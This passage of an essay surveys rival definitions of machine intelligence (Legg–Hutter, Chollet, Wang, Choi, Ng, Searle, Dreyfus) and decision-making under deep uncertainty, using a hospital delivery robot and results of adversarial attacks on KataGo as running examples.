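| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

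Some defences stopped the original attack, but none stopped an attacker trained to beat it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring.

These results are from 2022 to 2024, so they are weak evidence about today's programs, but they show how far apart an average and a worst case can be. KataGo's average score against ordinary opponents was close to perfect, and giving the ring strategy a tiny weight would hardly have changed it. Its minimum score over all opponents would have put it near the bottom. That minimum is hard to measure, because an attack may fail only because the attacker wasn't good enough. A proof could establish the minimum, but one that checked the game position by position would have to cover about $2\times10^{170}$ legal positions.

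## The case that these definitions leave out intelligence itself

A Go champion who lost a game to the ring strategy would watch for it in the next one. The fixed copy of KataGo couldn't, because its training had ended, so the attacker kept winning with the same trick. Some critics argue that such cases show more than a lack of robustness, and that a system could make excellent decisions by any of the standards above and still lack intelligence.

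These critics disagree about whether the missing part affects how a system behaves. Some expect a system without it to fail where an intelligent one would succeed, which can be tested. Others say that two systems could always behave identically even though only one of them is intelligent. No experiment can settle this second dispute, because it is about what the word "intelligent" means, or about something people value besides good decisions.

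### Skill and the speed of acquiring it

Developers can raise a program's skill at almost any fixed task by giving it more training data or building in more knowledge. ARC Prize, which runs AI tests based on the ideas of researcher François Chollet, says this lets developers "buy" skill and hides how well the program generalises.

In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Slightly simplified, his formula is

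$$I=\operatorname*{Avg}_{T}\Big[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{B_T+E_{T,C}}\Big].$$

Here $T$ is a task from some agreed range, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill it requires, and $\omega_T$ is how much the task counts. A curriculum $C$ is a sequence of experiences that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. $B_T$ is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and $E_{T,C}$ is the relevant information it gained from experience. The generalisation difficulty $G_{T,C}$ measures how much of the solution goes beyond what the curriculum covered.

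Suppose four delivery robots reach the same success rate in a new hospital. The fraction in the formula might then look like this, using invented figures.

| Robot | Generalisation difficulty | Built-in knowledge | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Trained at length | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Supplied with maps | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Trained in a near-copy of the hospital | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

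All four robots are equally intelligent under a definition based on good decisions in this hospital, but Chollet's formula distinguishes between them. If somebody moves the robots to a building that no one prepared them for, the quick learner should be working well again before the others.

Legg and Hutter can reply that their score already counts learning. An agent isn't told which environment it is in, and one that takes a thousand steps to work that out usually misses rewards that a quicker agent collects. But the score doesn't penalize built-in knowledge. A designer could build in good policies for the simplest environments, which carry most of the weight, and get a high score from an agent that learns very little. This is a problem for someone buying a robot for tasks nobody has thought of yet, though not for someone who only wants deliveries in one hospital.

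The mathematics of Chollet's definition is weaker than the idea. He measures generalisation difficulty as

$$G=\frac{K(\text{solution}\mid\text{training solution})}{K(\text{solution})},$$

where the numerator is the length of the shortest program that produces the full solution when given the best solution for the training situations. The logician Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that the choice of programming language can change this ratio completely. If the two lengths are 1 and 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to both, the ratio is 1,000,001 to 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1. One could fix a language with as little built in as possible, but no program can even approximate $K$ to within a fixed error. Gurevich concludes that the formalism serves as inspiration and that Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on it.

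Chen objects to the definition itself because children learn many things faster than adults, so people would become less intelligent as they grew up. That fits poorly with the everyday meaning of the word, though psychologists do recognise an ability to solve unfamiliar problems, fluid intelligence, that declines through adulthood. Chen also imagines a student who learns the first 90% of a subject quickly and then slows down, while another starts slowly and overtakes the first. Chollet's formula can rank them because it specifies the required level of skill, but the ranking then depends on the level the tester picks.

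In another objection, Chen misreads Chollet's definition as assuming unlimited data and computing power. He argues that AI systems would then count as far more intelligent than people because they memorise so much so fast. Chollet wanted to prevent that result, so his formula divides by experience.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Wang also puts learning at the centre, but he focuses more on the conditions under which it happens. He defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system must be finite, so it has to manage its memory and speed. It must work in real time, so a new task can arrive at any moment and an answer loses value as time passes. And it must be open, so it can't reject a task because of its content.

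The delivery robot with two routes meets none of the interesting parts of this definition. Suppose a nurse asks it, halfway to the ward, to look for a missing patient. It has no procedure for that and no time to consider every possibility. On Wang's view, the robot would need intelligence at this point, but it needs none to follow a known procedure perfectly.

Wang distinguishes his view from Simon's bounded rationality. A system with limited resources can do well by accepting only tasks within its abilities, but Wang's openness condition rules out that strategy. He also defines adaptation by the attempt, not the result. A robot that learns from a month of experience that the lift is fastest has still adapted, even if the lift breaks down the next day. A system with a fixed ability can be simpler and better than an adaptive one where nothing changes, and neither does well where everything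 is unpredictable. Intelligence is useful in between, where the past is a decent but unreliable guide.

Legg and Hutter left resource limits out of their definition and called adding them "either superfluous, or wrong". Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit, and that people don't usually think it intelligent to evaluate every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. Wang's argument is stronger if "intelligence" has its ordinary meaning, but Legg and Hutter could still say that they are measuring something else worth measuring.

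Bounded optimality is harder for Wang to criticize, because it has resource limits built in. Wang objects that Russell's agent runs one program selected from a given set, while his own system, NARS, assembles a new procedure from small reasoning steps each time a problem comes up, and may handle the same problem differently the next day. But a system that assembles procedures is itself a program, and if it outperforms every rival on a machine that faces unexpected tasks at unexpected times, it is the bounded-optimal program for that machine. The remaining disagreement is about the class of environments. Russell and Subramanian need a probability for each environment to define which program is best, and Wang denies that an open system can have trustworthy probabilities.

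Chen cites a survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis in which 56% of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, more than for any of the other eight definitions. Still, Chen considers adaptation too broad, since bacteria adapt, tardigrades survive freezing, and birds migrate partly by instinct. Most of these examples don't apply to Wang's definition, because he counts only changes that an individual makes during its lifetime as a result of its own experience, and he treats instinct as the opposite of intelligence. A microbe that did learn from experience would count as slightly intelligent, which Wang could accept, since he thinks intelligence comes in degrees.

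Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls this the most important definition so far but thinks "adaptation" needs narrowing, because sand also adapts to the shape of a bucket. He adds that an intelligent system must be able to adapt under arbitrary constraints that it or someone else imposes at will. A person can wash the dishes without breaking any, or wash them before noon. A person can also decide to finish marking essays by noon to keep the afternoon free for writing, but evolution can't take on such a constraint.

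Thórisson also gives reasoning a larger role. Someone who has never seen rollerblades can dismiss a salesman's claim that they let the wearer walk through walls, because it contradicts a well-supported rule about solid objects. Without reasoning from such rules, an agent would have too many possibilities to examine. He argues that no other method could work in the real world, because even an hour's walk through a city involves too many interacting details for anyone to work out in advance and store in a table.

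### The lookup table and the Chinese room

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a table that holds a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Within that length it would pass Turing's test without doing any thinking, and any intelligence in its replies would belong to the people who wrote them.

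A finite table could also come as close to the maximum Legg–Hutter score as its designer liked, if observations come from a finite list and storage is unlimited. The rewards in any environment add up to at most 1, so nearly all of the reward arrives within some finite number of steps. A finite number of environments also accounts for nearly all of the weight in the score. The designer could therefore write down what the highest-scoring agent would do after every history up to the necessary length.

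One reply to Block's argument is that nobody could build the lookup table. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, calculates that a table covering 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words needs $10^{400}$ entries, while the observable universe has about $10^{80}$ atoms. This reply doesn't refute the argument, because a definition should also classify imaginary cases correctly. Bounded optimality handles the problem somewhat better than the Legg–Hutter score. On any machine that could exist, a program that copes with open-ended conversation has to compute its answers, so hardware limits exclude the table without any rule about inner processes.

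Choi prefers to put the inner process into the definition. The intelligence density of a system $S$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(S)=\frac{\log_2 N(S)}{C(S)},$$

where $C(S)$ is the length of the system's full description in bits and $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if neither helps to predict the other. A system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of outputs, and it knows if a fixed description covers an unlimited number.

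Multiplication shows the difference. A table of all products of one-digit numbers takes about 700 bits. Long multiplication needs that table plus rules for carrying, or about 800 bits in all.

| Numbers to multiply | Density of a full table | Density of the school method |
|---|---|---|
| One digit each | 0.0095 | 0.0083 |
| Two digits each | 0.000095 | 0.017 |
| 100 digits each | about $10^{-200}$ | 0.83 |

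The table is slightly better for one-digit numbers but impractical for longer ones. Choi makes the same distinction between an electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed width and a short addition program. The circuit needs more parts for every extra digit, so in Choi's terms it computes without knowing, while the program knows. The two give identical answers over any range that both cover.

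A tester can detect memorising by asking one question whose answer isn't stored, so in practice Block's worry is about behaviour. It becomes a dispute about the word "intelligence" only if the table of stored answers covers everything anyone will ever ask.

John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, from 1980, is harder to turn into a test. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules for matching symbols to symbols and returns answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that no program could produce understanding merely by running, because a program only manipulates symbols by their form, and form isn't enough for meaning.

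The best-known reply is that the man is only one part, and the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors, making him the whole system, and still not know what any of the words meant. Choi complains that this debate never defined understanding, and looks instead at what the rulebook must contain. A questioner can ask for the product of any two numbers, so a finite book can't list all the answers and must contain general rules. Someone used their knowledge to write those rules, which can now be used to answer questions the writer never considered. Choi then argues that wherever correctness can be specified, meaning is nothing more than selecting the right operations and putting them in the right order.

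The argument establishes that the room generalises, but it doesn't refute Searle, who had already granted that the room gives correct answers. Identifying meaning with whatever produces those answers assumes the point he denied. Choi leaves conscious experience out of the theory, but many people who find the Chinese room convincing probably have something like experience in mind.

Anyone who defines intelligence as making good decisions can accept Searle's Chinese room story. The room decides well about what to write, so it is intelligent in that sense, whether or not anything in it understands Chinese. Searle's argument assumes that the room behaves exactly like a Chinese speaker, so we can't use it to predict any error the room will make.

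### Deciding what matters

The delivery robot's problem was easy to solve because its designer had already reduced a hospital to two routes, a probability and three values. The designer had left out the colour of the walls, the date of the last fire drill and the visitor waving from a doorway. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued around 1990 that this reduction was the hard part of intelligence, and that researchers were doing it themselves before giving the rest of the problem to a machine.

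Brooks built robots with no central description of the world to reason about. One layer of control made the robot avoid obstacles, another made it wander, and a higher one made it head for distant places. Each layer linked sensors fairly directly to movement. The robots could get around real, cluttered offices. He thought the world was its own best model, since a robot that keeps sensing its surroundings doesn't need to store a description that may be wrong.

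The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the same assumption in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A program might hold thousands of facts about hospitals. To act, it must pick out the few that are relevant to its situation, so it needs rules about relevance. But which rules apply also depends on the situation, so it needs further rules, and so on. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and practised skills, which make certain things stand out before they start reasoning. A tired person, for example, sees a chair as somewhere to sit without sorting through its other properties.

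John Vervaeke and other cognitive scientists now study this ability under the name "relevance realisation". In 2024 Johannes Jaeger, Vervaeke and others argued that it can't be an algorithm. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, and somebody must judge what is relevant before they can define one. On their account, living things can make that judgement because they must constantly keep themselves alive, so some features of their surroundings matter to them.

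Chen responds to the objection that intelligence requires a body by considering only AI agents with senses and limbs, and then comparing their intelligence separately. This answers critics who think computers lack only senses and limbs, but not Dreyfus, who thought the body mattered because it determines what an agent notices.

Learning is a better reply to Dreyfus's regress, which affects a program that consults explicit rules about relevance. A learning system need not consult any. If wet floors help to predict a fall and wall colour never does, training gives wet floors more influence on the robot's choices and leaves wall colour with almost none. Nobody has to list either in advance, provided that the sensors register them. AIXI is the extreme case, since it starts with no specification of which features of its observations matter and learns this from what follows them.

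This reply shifts the problem to the robot's designer but doesn't quite solve it. The robot learns that wet floors matter because the designer decided that a fall would reduce its reward. Reward plays the part that Dreyfus gave to needs. The critics have found a real limit on behaviour if machines of this kind still miss what matters in unfamiliar places. But if the machines come to notice what matters as reliably as animals do, the remaining objection is that the machines' concerns aren't their own.

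### Where goals come from

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) make a related complaint from inside the field. They name three assumptions behind most research on learning from reward:

- Researchers concentrate on modelling environments and say little about agents.
- They treat learning as finding the solution to a task, when it might be better to think of it as adaptation.
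- They assume that maximising a reward signal can express every goal.

Abel and colleagues would drop the first two entirely and treat the third with more nuance.

The complaint about learning fits the delivery robot's calculation, which ended once the values settled at 37.40 and 40, but it fits the general theory less well. If the hospital keeps changing and the robot can't see all of the changes, a robot following the best policy keeps learning for as long as it works. AIXI also never stops updating its beliefs. Training a system once and then freezing it is common practice, but the mathematics doesn't require it.

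Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, observe that the earlier paper recommends adaptation without defining it. They take their definition from evolution, which they describe as combining two processes. One improves organisms at a fixed job, much as an optimiser would. The other produces variety without a target, because organisms escape competition by finding new niches, change their surroundings and so create new problems for one another, and can survive without being the best, as long as they are good enough.

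Seeking variety can help a robot find the pharmacy in a building. If the robot is rewarded for being close to the pharmacy, it may drive into a dead end on the other side of the pharmacy wall and stay there, because every way out lowers its score. A robot that just tries to reach places it hasn't been will leave the dead end and may find the door by accident. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, whose work Hamidi and Deacon draw on, found this effect in simulated mazes, where searching for novelty solved a deceptive maze far more often than searching for the exit.

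This is a claim about behaviour, and the evidence supports it for some problems. But it is a stronger objection to badly chosen rewards than to using rewards at all. If the robot had been rewarded only for reaching the pharmacy, it would have had no reason to prefer the dead end, and a good optimiser would have explored. A program can also calculate novelty and maximise it.

Hamidi and Deacon anticipate that last point, arguing that an engineer who adds a bonus for curiosity has replaced one human-designed objective with another, so the agent's standard of success still comes from people. They then ask where an animal's standard comes from. An animal finds food rewarding because its body must keep blood sugar, temperature and other variables within limits. Evolution set those limits, but it can't be the final answer because it works only on things that already maintain and copy themselves.

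The proposed starting point is a chemical system that Deacon calls an autogen, which combines two processes. In one, molecules act as catalysts that speed up one another's production. In the other, molecules assemble themselves into a shell. Either process alone runs until it uses up its materials, as a candle flame does. But if the first process also produces the material for the shell, the shell forms around the catalysts and keeps them from drifting apart. When the shell breaks, the released catalysts rebuild it. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting even though nobody set it that goal.

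Hamidi and Deacon concede that they haven't shown how such a process could lead to evolution-like selection inside a brain, and they don't think a minimal agent of this kind explains human agency. They claim only that it is a necessary first step.

Even that claim is about what makes something an agent with goals of its own, and one can accept it without changing the definition of intelligence. People often judge how cleverly someone pursues a goal without asking where it came from. A chess player who took up the game because her parents insisted doesn't play worse for that reason. An agent with an assigned goal can also choose other goals along the way. Thórisson's teacher, who decides to finish marking by noon, has set a new goal to serve an existing one, and an ordinary planner can do that too. Only final ends fall outside the theory. Critics who think wisdom about final ends is part of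 intelligence use the word more broadly than Russell does, as many people do.

### Rival definitions from 2025 and 2026

Each of the recent alternatives is meant to keep the exactness of a formal definition while coming closer to the ordinary concept of intelligence, so Carnap's four tests are a good way to judge them.

Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. The requirement to benefit excludes a weather forecasting system, which only predicts, and an agent that might sit in a dark room forever because it cares only about avoiding surprises. The definition does well on similarity, and it is fruitful because testers can easily check whether a prediction came true. It is less exact, because observers can disagree about what counts as a benefit. Chen gives the example of an animal licking its wound, which looks intelligent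 to someone who thinks licking helps and foolish to someone who thinks it causes infection.

An agent that predicts what each action will lead to and takes the most beneficial one is very close to the agent of expected utility theory. The main difference is that the agent must benefit by predicting, so a robot that follows a well-chosen fixed rule wouldn't qualify. Chen argues that the difference is bigger because reward maximisation favours greed, like a child who eats one marshmallow now instead of waiting for two. That misdescribes the standard theory, which adds up rewards over time. In the repeated delivery problem, the long-term calculation made the cautious route best.

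Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, starts from concepts. A system is intelligent with respect to a concept if, given some examples of it, the system can produce others. Given a horse as an example of transport, it might come up with a car. Formally, let $S$ be the examples, $\hat S$ the system's products, and $F$ a set of judges who each give every item a mark between 0 and 1. A scoring rule $\sigma$ turns a judge's marks into one number, such as their average. The system is $\varepsilon$-intelligent if

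$$\sup_{f\in F}\big|\sigma(f(S))-\sigma(f(\hat S))\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

meaning that no judge can tell the two sets apart by more than $\varepsilon$.

Ng's definition is simple, and it is exact once someone has chosen the judges. It also covers image generators, which may have no obvious environment or reward. Ng treats the Turing test as a special case in which the concept is human conversation and the judges are people, and he argues that the Legg–Hutter score captures one aspect of the same idea. He accepts that a system can qualify as intelligent by memorising, even if it cannot learn, and he counts a species producing offspring as an expression of intelligence.

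The definition fails because it relies on similarity, and it fails more badly than those examples suggest. A photocopier that returns the examples it was given produces a set identical to $S$. Every judge gives the two sets the same marks, so the difference is zero and the definition counts the photocopier as perfectly intelligent about any concept whose examples it can copy. The formula doesn't require the products to be new, though Ng could add that requirement.

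Choi's intelligence density has the same weakness. A program that repeats whatever someone types has a very short description and unlimited outputs, which are as independent of one another as the inputs were. Its density therefore grows without limit, and it meets the formal condition for knowing its domain. Choi says that the measure ignores correctness, and that a system with wrong answers may be a powerful but badly calibrated generaliser. The definition's distinction between memorising and knowing is still useful, because it matches the one in complexity theory between a single program for inputs of every size and a separate circuit for each size. But the measure ranks the repeating program above a pocket calculator, so it doesn't capture what most people mean by intelligence. The older definitions handle this case better, because an agent that only repeats its observations earns little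 reward in most environments.

When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about Chollet's definition, Valiant replied that it was a model, but asked which real-world phenomenon it corresponded to. He would ask the same of anyone who proposes such a definition. He doubts that any model fits the broad everyday idea of intelligence, and has defined a narrower concept, educability, to describe what sets human thinking apart. Chollet could answer that some systems master new tasks from much less experience than others, and Wang that some cope when they have no procedure left to follow. The definition based on good decisions also corresponds to a fairly clear phenomenon, since some systems get closer to a stated objective than others in the same setting. But economists and engineers studied that phenomenon for decades without needing to call it intelligence.

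## Can the setting be specified in advance?

Someone has to describe a setting before anyone can compare how well two systems decide in it. The description lists the available actions, the possible states of the world and the result of each action in each state. For the delivery robot this takes a few lines. Some economists, philosophers and engineers argue that nobody can write such a description for many of the problems that call for intelligence.

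### Small worlds and large worlds

Leonard Savage, who derived probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences, thought it would be "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory everywhere. He used two proverbs to explain where it applied, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore turns them into definitions. A small world is one in which a person can always look before leaping, while a large world has some bridges that nobody can cross before coming to them.

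*Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives an example of each. A manufacturer who wants to use as little tin as possible in a can is in a small world and can safely claim that no other design uses less. A company designing flight controls for an aircraft can't make a similar claim, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain.

Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another, but making them consistent takes a lot of work. In Binmore's reconstruction, the person imagines every course the evidence might take, asks what they would believe at the end of each, adjusts these beliefs until they fit together, and only then derives a prior from them. Many later Bayesians reversed the order, starting from a prior and using Bayes' rule to derive all later beliefs.

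Suppose the delivery robot's designer is sure that the chance of a fall on the short route, $p$, lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and the robot then falls on 8 of its first 20 trips. Even at $p=0.15$, that many falls would happen less than 1% of the time. Bayes' rule moves the robot's estimate of $p$ towards 0.15 but never past it. An engineer would wonder whether a wheel had come loose, but the designer never listed that possibility. The designer could have added "something else is wrong" to the list, but the robot would still need a value for each route in that case.

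Binmore compares applying Savage's theory everywhere to applying Euclid's geometry everywhere. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees on a building site, but a triangle drawn on the globe from the North Pole to two points a quarter of the way round the equator from each other has three right angles. In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore counts scientific discovery and macroeconomics among the large worlds, where he thinks the Bayesian theory needs changing.

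One change Binmore proposes is to give an unfamiliar event a lower and an upper probability. If an urn holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown mix, the probability of red is 1/3, but the probability of white could be anything from 0 to 2/3. Binmore would evaluate a bet on white by a weighted average of these two limits. This avoids inventing a mix, but someone still has to choose the weights, and the agent must at least know that white balls exist.

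### Uncertainty that data can reduce and uncertainty that they can't

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction between risk, where the outcome is unknown but the chances can be measured, and uncertainty, where they can't. A firm with records of a million robot trips faces risk when it predicts how often its robots will fall, but uncertainty when it predicts whether hospitals will still want delivery robots in 30 years. Economists now also call this second kind deep uncertainty or ambiguity. Townsend and colleagues (2024), who analysed Knight's published and unpublished writings, contrast statistical uncertainty, which concerns what is actual, with what Knight regarded as true uncertainty, which concerns what is possible at all.

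In the book that Abbass and colleagues edited, Darryn Reid divides uncertainty further. He reads Knight as describing ignorance, which better information could in principle remove. Uncertainty about very rare events can also be of this kind, because someone who watched for long enough would learn how often they happen. Reid contrasts this with a view he finds in John Maynard Keynes that some questions about the future have no answer in advance, however much anyone knows.

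Reid makes this exact with the concept of an ergodic process, in which the average over one long history matches the average over all possible histories, so observing for longer reveals more about how the process works. A non-ergodic process can look stable for years and then change permanently. Pure chance also produces misleading patterns. For example, the longest run of heads in a million coin flips is usually about 19. Reid partly blames the financial crisis of 2007–08 on firms that trusted precise risk models because the models had worked for a long time.

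Reid traces the deepest uncertainty to self-reference. People act on their expectations about a market, and their actions determine what the market does. He compares predicting such a system with the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever finish. Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case.

The comparison fits some cases better than others. Suppose a hospital app publishes a forecast of the share of staff who will use the lift at noon. If a forecast of $f$ leads a share $0.8-0.6f$ to use it, a forecast of 50% comes true. But if everyone takes the lift when the forecast is below 50% and nobody does otherwise, no published forecast can be right. Self-reference therefore rules out prediction in only some systems, and Reid doesn't establish how common those are.

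For such conditions Reid recommends what investors call a barbell strategy. The agent spends most of its resources on avoiding failures it couldn't survive, and the rest on bets that it could survive losing and that might bring enormous gains. A hospital could keep nearly all its robots on the long route and let one cheap robot try out new ones. The agent needs to know what would ruin it, but it doesn't need to predict the future. Reid thinks this self-knowledge, though necessarily incomplete, is more manageable than knowledge of the whole environment.

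### Answers that never arrive

Even in a stable world, some uncertainty remains however much data is collected. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, first written in 2025 and revised in May 2026, Dominitz and Manski use this to explain what intelligence adds to decision theory. They suggest that it adds the ability to specify a realistic set of possible states. They don't think it adds speed of calculation, because an abacus isn't more intelligent than its owner. An agent that specifies too small a set claims knowledge it doesn't have, and one that specifies too large a set ignores credible information. They admit that this account of intelligence is still vague, because "realistic" and "credible" are vague.

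Suppose a survey asks people whether they would trust a robot to deliver medicine. Only 60% answer, and 70% of those say yes. If $x$ is the share who would have said yes among the other 40%, the true share in the population is

$$0.6\times0.7+0.4x=0.42+0.4x.$$

Since $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the true share lies between 42% and 82%. Asking 100,000 people instead of 1,000 reduces the margin of error on the 70% figure from about 3.7 percentage points to about 0.4. But if 60% still answer, the range for the true share stays just as wide. To narrow it, the researcher needs a different kind of data, such as official records, or an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

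| Assumption about those who didn't answer | Share of the population saying yes |
|---|---|
| None | 42% to 82% |
| Within 10 points of those who answered | 66% to 74% |
| Same as those who answered | 70% |
| Every value of $x$ equally likely | 62% on average |

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The usual assumption, that answers are missing at random, produces the exact figure of 70%, but people who distrust robots may be the ones who ignore surveys about them. Dominitz and Manski give a more extreme example from a May 2024 poll on the US presidential election. Among respondents, 54.4% supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. Without assumptions about the rest, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

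The same gap affects every decision, because nobody can observe what would have happened after a different choice. If the robot took the short route on dry days and the long one on wet days, it couldn't learn from its record how the short route performs in the wet. Unlike a pollster, an agent that can act can get around this by choosing the route by coin flip, which makes the missing outcomes missing at random by design. Dominitz and Manski accept that an ideal randomised experiment justifies the assumption, but point out that such experiments are rare. Climate scientists, for example, have only one climate history to observe.

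### Simplicity as a substitute for evidence

A supporter of the Legg–Hutter score could fill the gap with Solomonoff's prior, which gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. Dominitz and Manski reject this use of Occam's razor. They argue that people mean very different things by "simple", and they know of no serious reason to believe simpler environments are more likely to be real. Computer scientists have good practical reasons to prefer simple models, which take less computation and often predict better on new data, but that doesn't mean the world is simple. "Missing at random" is a very simple assumption, so Occam's razor would favour it here whether or not it was true.

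They also ask why a scientist should pick just one hypothesis when several fit the data. That complaint doesn't apply to AIXI, which keeps every hypothesis that fits. Anyone who spreads probability over all programs must also have some preference for simplicity. There are only finitely many programs of each length and infinitely many lengths, so the total probability given to each length has to shrink towards zero as the length increases. But this doesn't justify halving the weight for each extra bit, and it doesn't determine how to rank the shorter programs.

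The weights matter more here than in ordinary prediction, where new observations correct a poor prior. In the survey, one agent may start by treating every value of $x$ as equally likely, and another by assuming that $x$ is 70%. After a billion answers, the first still estimates 62% and the second 70%.

Dominitz and Manski conclude that the present kind of machine learning isn't on course to outdo people at finding credible assumptions. In the published research they reviewed, researchers usually delete incomplete records or fill in the gaps, and they found no study that reports a range. This is good evidence about common practice but weak evidence about what a current language model can do, since they didn't test one. Calculating the range from 42% to 82% is easy once someone thinks of it. They also don't rule out that AI will someday find a better approach that no human can now imagine.

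### Rules for choosing without probabilities

An agent left with a range still has to act. If it has no probabilities for the possible states, it can't calculate expected utility, and decision theorists have proposed several other rules. Worst-case planning takes the action whose lowest value is highest. In 1951 Savage criticised this as too pessimistic and suggested minimising regret, the difference between what an action achieves and what the best action would have achieved in the same state. In symbols, the agent chooses the action $c$ that solves

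$$\min_{c}\ \max_{s}\ \Big[\max_{d}w(d,s)-w(c,s)\Big],$$

where $w(c,s)$ is the value of action $c$ in state $s$, and $d$ runs over all the available actions.

For a single trip with $p$ between 0.05 and 0.15, the short route is worth between 7.5 and 2.5, and the long route is always worth 4.

| Route | Regret if $p=0.05$ | Regret if $p=0.15$ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
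| Long | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

Minimax regret therefore selects the short route and worst-case planning selects the long one, although both rules use the same model and the same values. On repeated trips, both select the long route, because its largest regret is then 11.7 and the short route's is 29.4.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the robot doesn't choose can change its choice among the others. Suppose $p$ is either 0.05 or 0.15, depending on where the cleaners have mopped, and the hospital opens a tunnel. On days when $p$ is 0.15 the tunnel is dry and worth 8, and on the other days it is wet and worth 0. The largest regrets become 5.5 for the short route, 4 for the long route and 7.5 for the tunnel, so the robot switches from the short route to the long one. Many people find this switch irrational, but a supporter can answer that the tunnel changes what the robot would miss by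 taking the short route.

Like worst-case planning, minimax regret is sensitive to the limits of the range. In the two-route version, it selects the short route whenever the midpoint of the range is below 0.12, so raising the upper limit from 0.15 to 0.20 reverses the decision.

Nothing in decision theory makes one of these rules the most intelligent. A definition of intelligence as good decision-making therefore has to specify a rule as well as a setting and an objective. Two agents that differ only in their rules can each make choices that look foolish under the other's rule. Choosing a prior would settle which rule to use, but the other rules are meant for cases in which nobody has good grounds for choosing a prior.

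### The argument that complex systems escape mathematics

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that a machine with general intelligence is impossible because it would need a mathematical model that nobody can ever obtain. In their view, human intelligence comes from a complex system, an organism embedded in a natural and social environment. Such systems evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, depend on context and have no fixed set of possible states. They say mathematics can model these systems only partially and for limited purposes.

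Like Reid, they rely on ergodicity. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, but one gain and one loss multiply wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If each player starts with a dollar, average wealth after 100 rounds is about $131, but the median player has half a cent and only about 14% have more than a dollar.

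Machine learning uses performance on past data to estimate performance on future data, and the usual guarantees require both sets of data to come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings never meet this condition, so excellent results in training and testing guarantee nothing about later performance.

They consider two theoretical replies. The first is a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They answer that the theorem guarantees only that suitable parameter values exist, not that training will find them. They add that it assumes a fixed function to approximate. The second reply is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. They accept that the mind is physical, but answer that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of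 roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, which nobody can measure.

These answers rebut the claim that the two replies show how to build such a machine, but they don't establish that building one is impossible. A process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to model. For example, a firm might toss a coin once for each robot to decide whether it spends its life in a busy hospital or a quiet one. No single robot's history would match the average across robots, yet the process can be described in one sentence. Peters's gamble is also completely specified, and an agent that cares about its typical long-run wealth can work out that it should decline. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, so the case for impossibility has to rest on their other claims about such systems.

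The loss of a guarantee also doesn't imply failure. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. Evolution produced that ability without a mathematical model of the brain. A machine might acquire a similar ability through training, without having to reproduce a brain. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that training data can never contain what the brain uses. The mathematics of ergodicity doesn't prove that claim about what machines can learn.

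### Whether every computable environment is enough

Supporters of the Legg–Hutter score make a more ambitious claim, that they have already specified the setting. If the real world is computable, it is among the environments the score covers, however much it changes. AIXI starts with a probability for every computable course of events, so it in effect accounts for all of them before acting. That makes all computable worlds small in Savage's sense.

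Landgrebe and Smith could accept most of this, because they deny that anyone can obtain the right model of a complex system. They don't claim that the system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known. A list of all possible programs contains the right one, just as a library of all possible books contains next year's newspapers. But using the list requires finding the right entry, and only an uncomputable agent can search all of it.

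A real machine has to leave most possibilities unexamined, so it can always encounter a situation it hasn't considered. Bounded optimality allows for this, since the best program for a limited machine may be one that copes well with surprises. But to identify that program, the designer must state how likely different environments are, and so again faces the problem of specifying the setting in advance.

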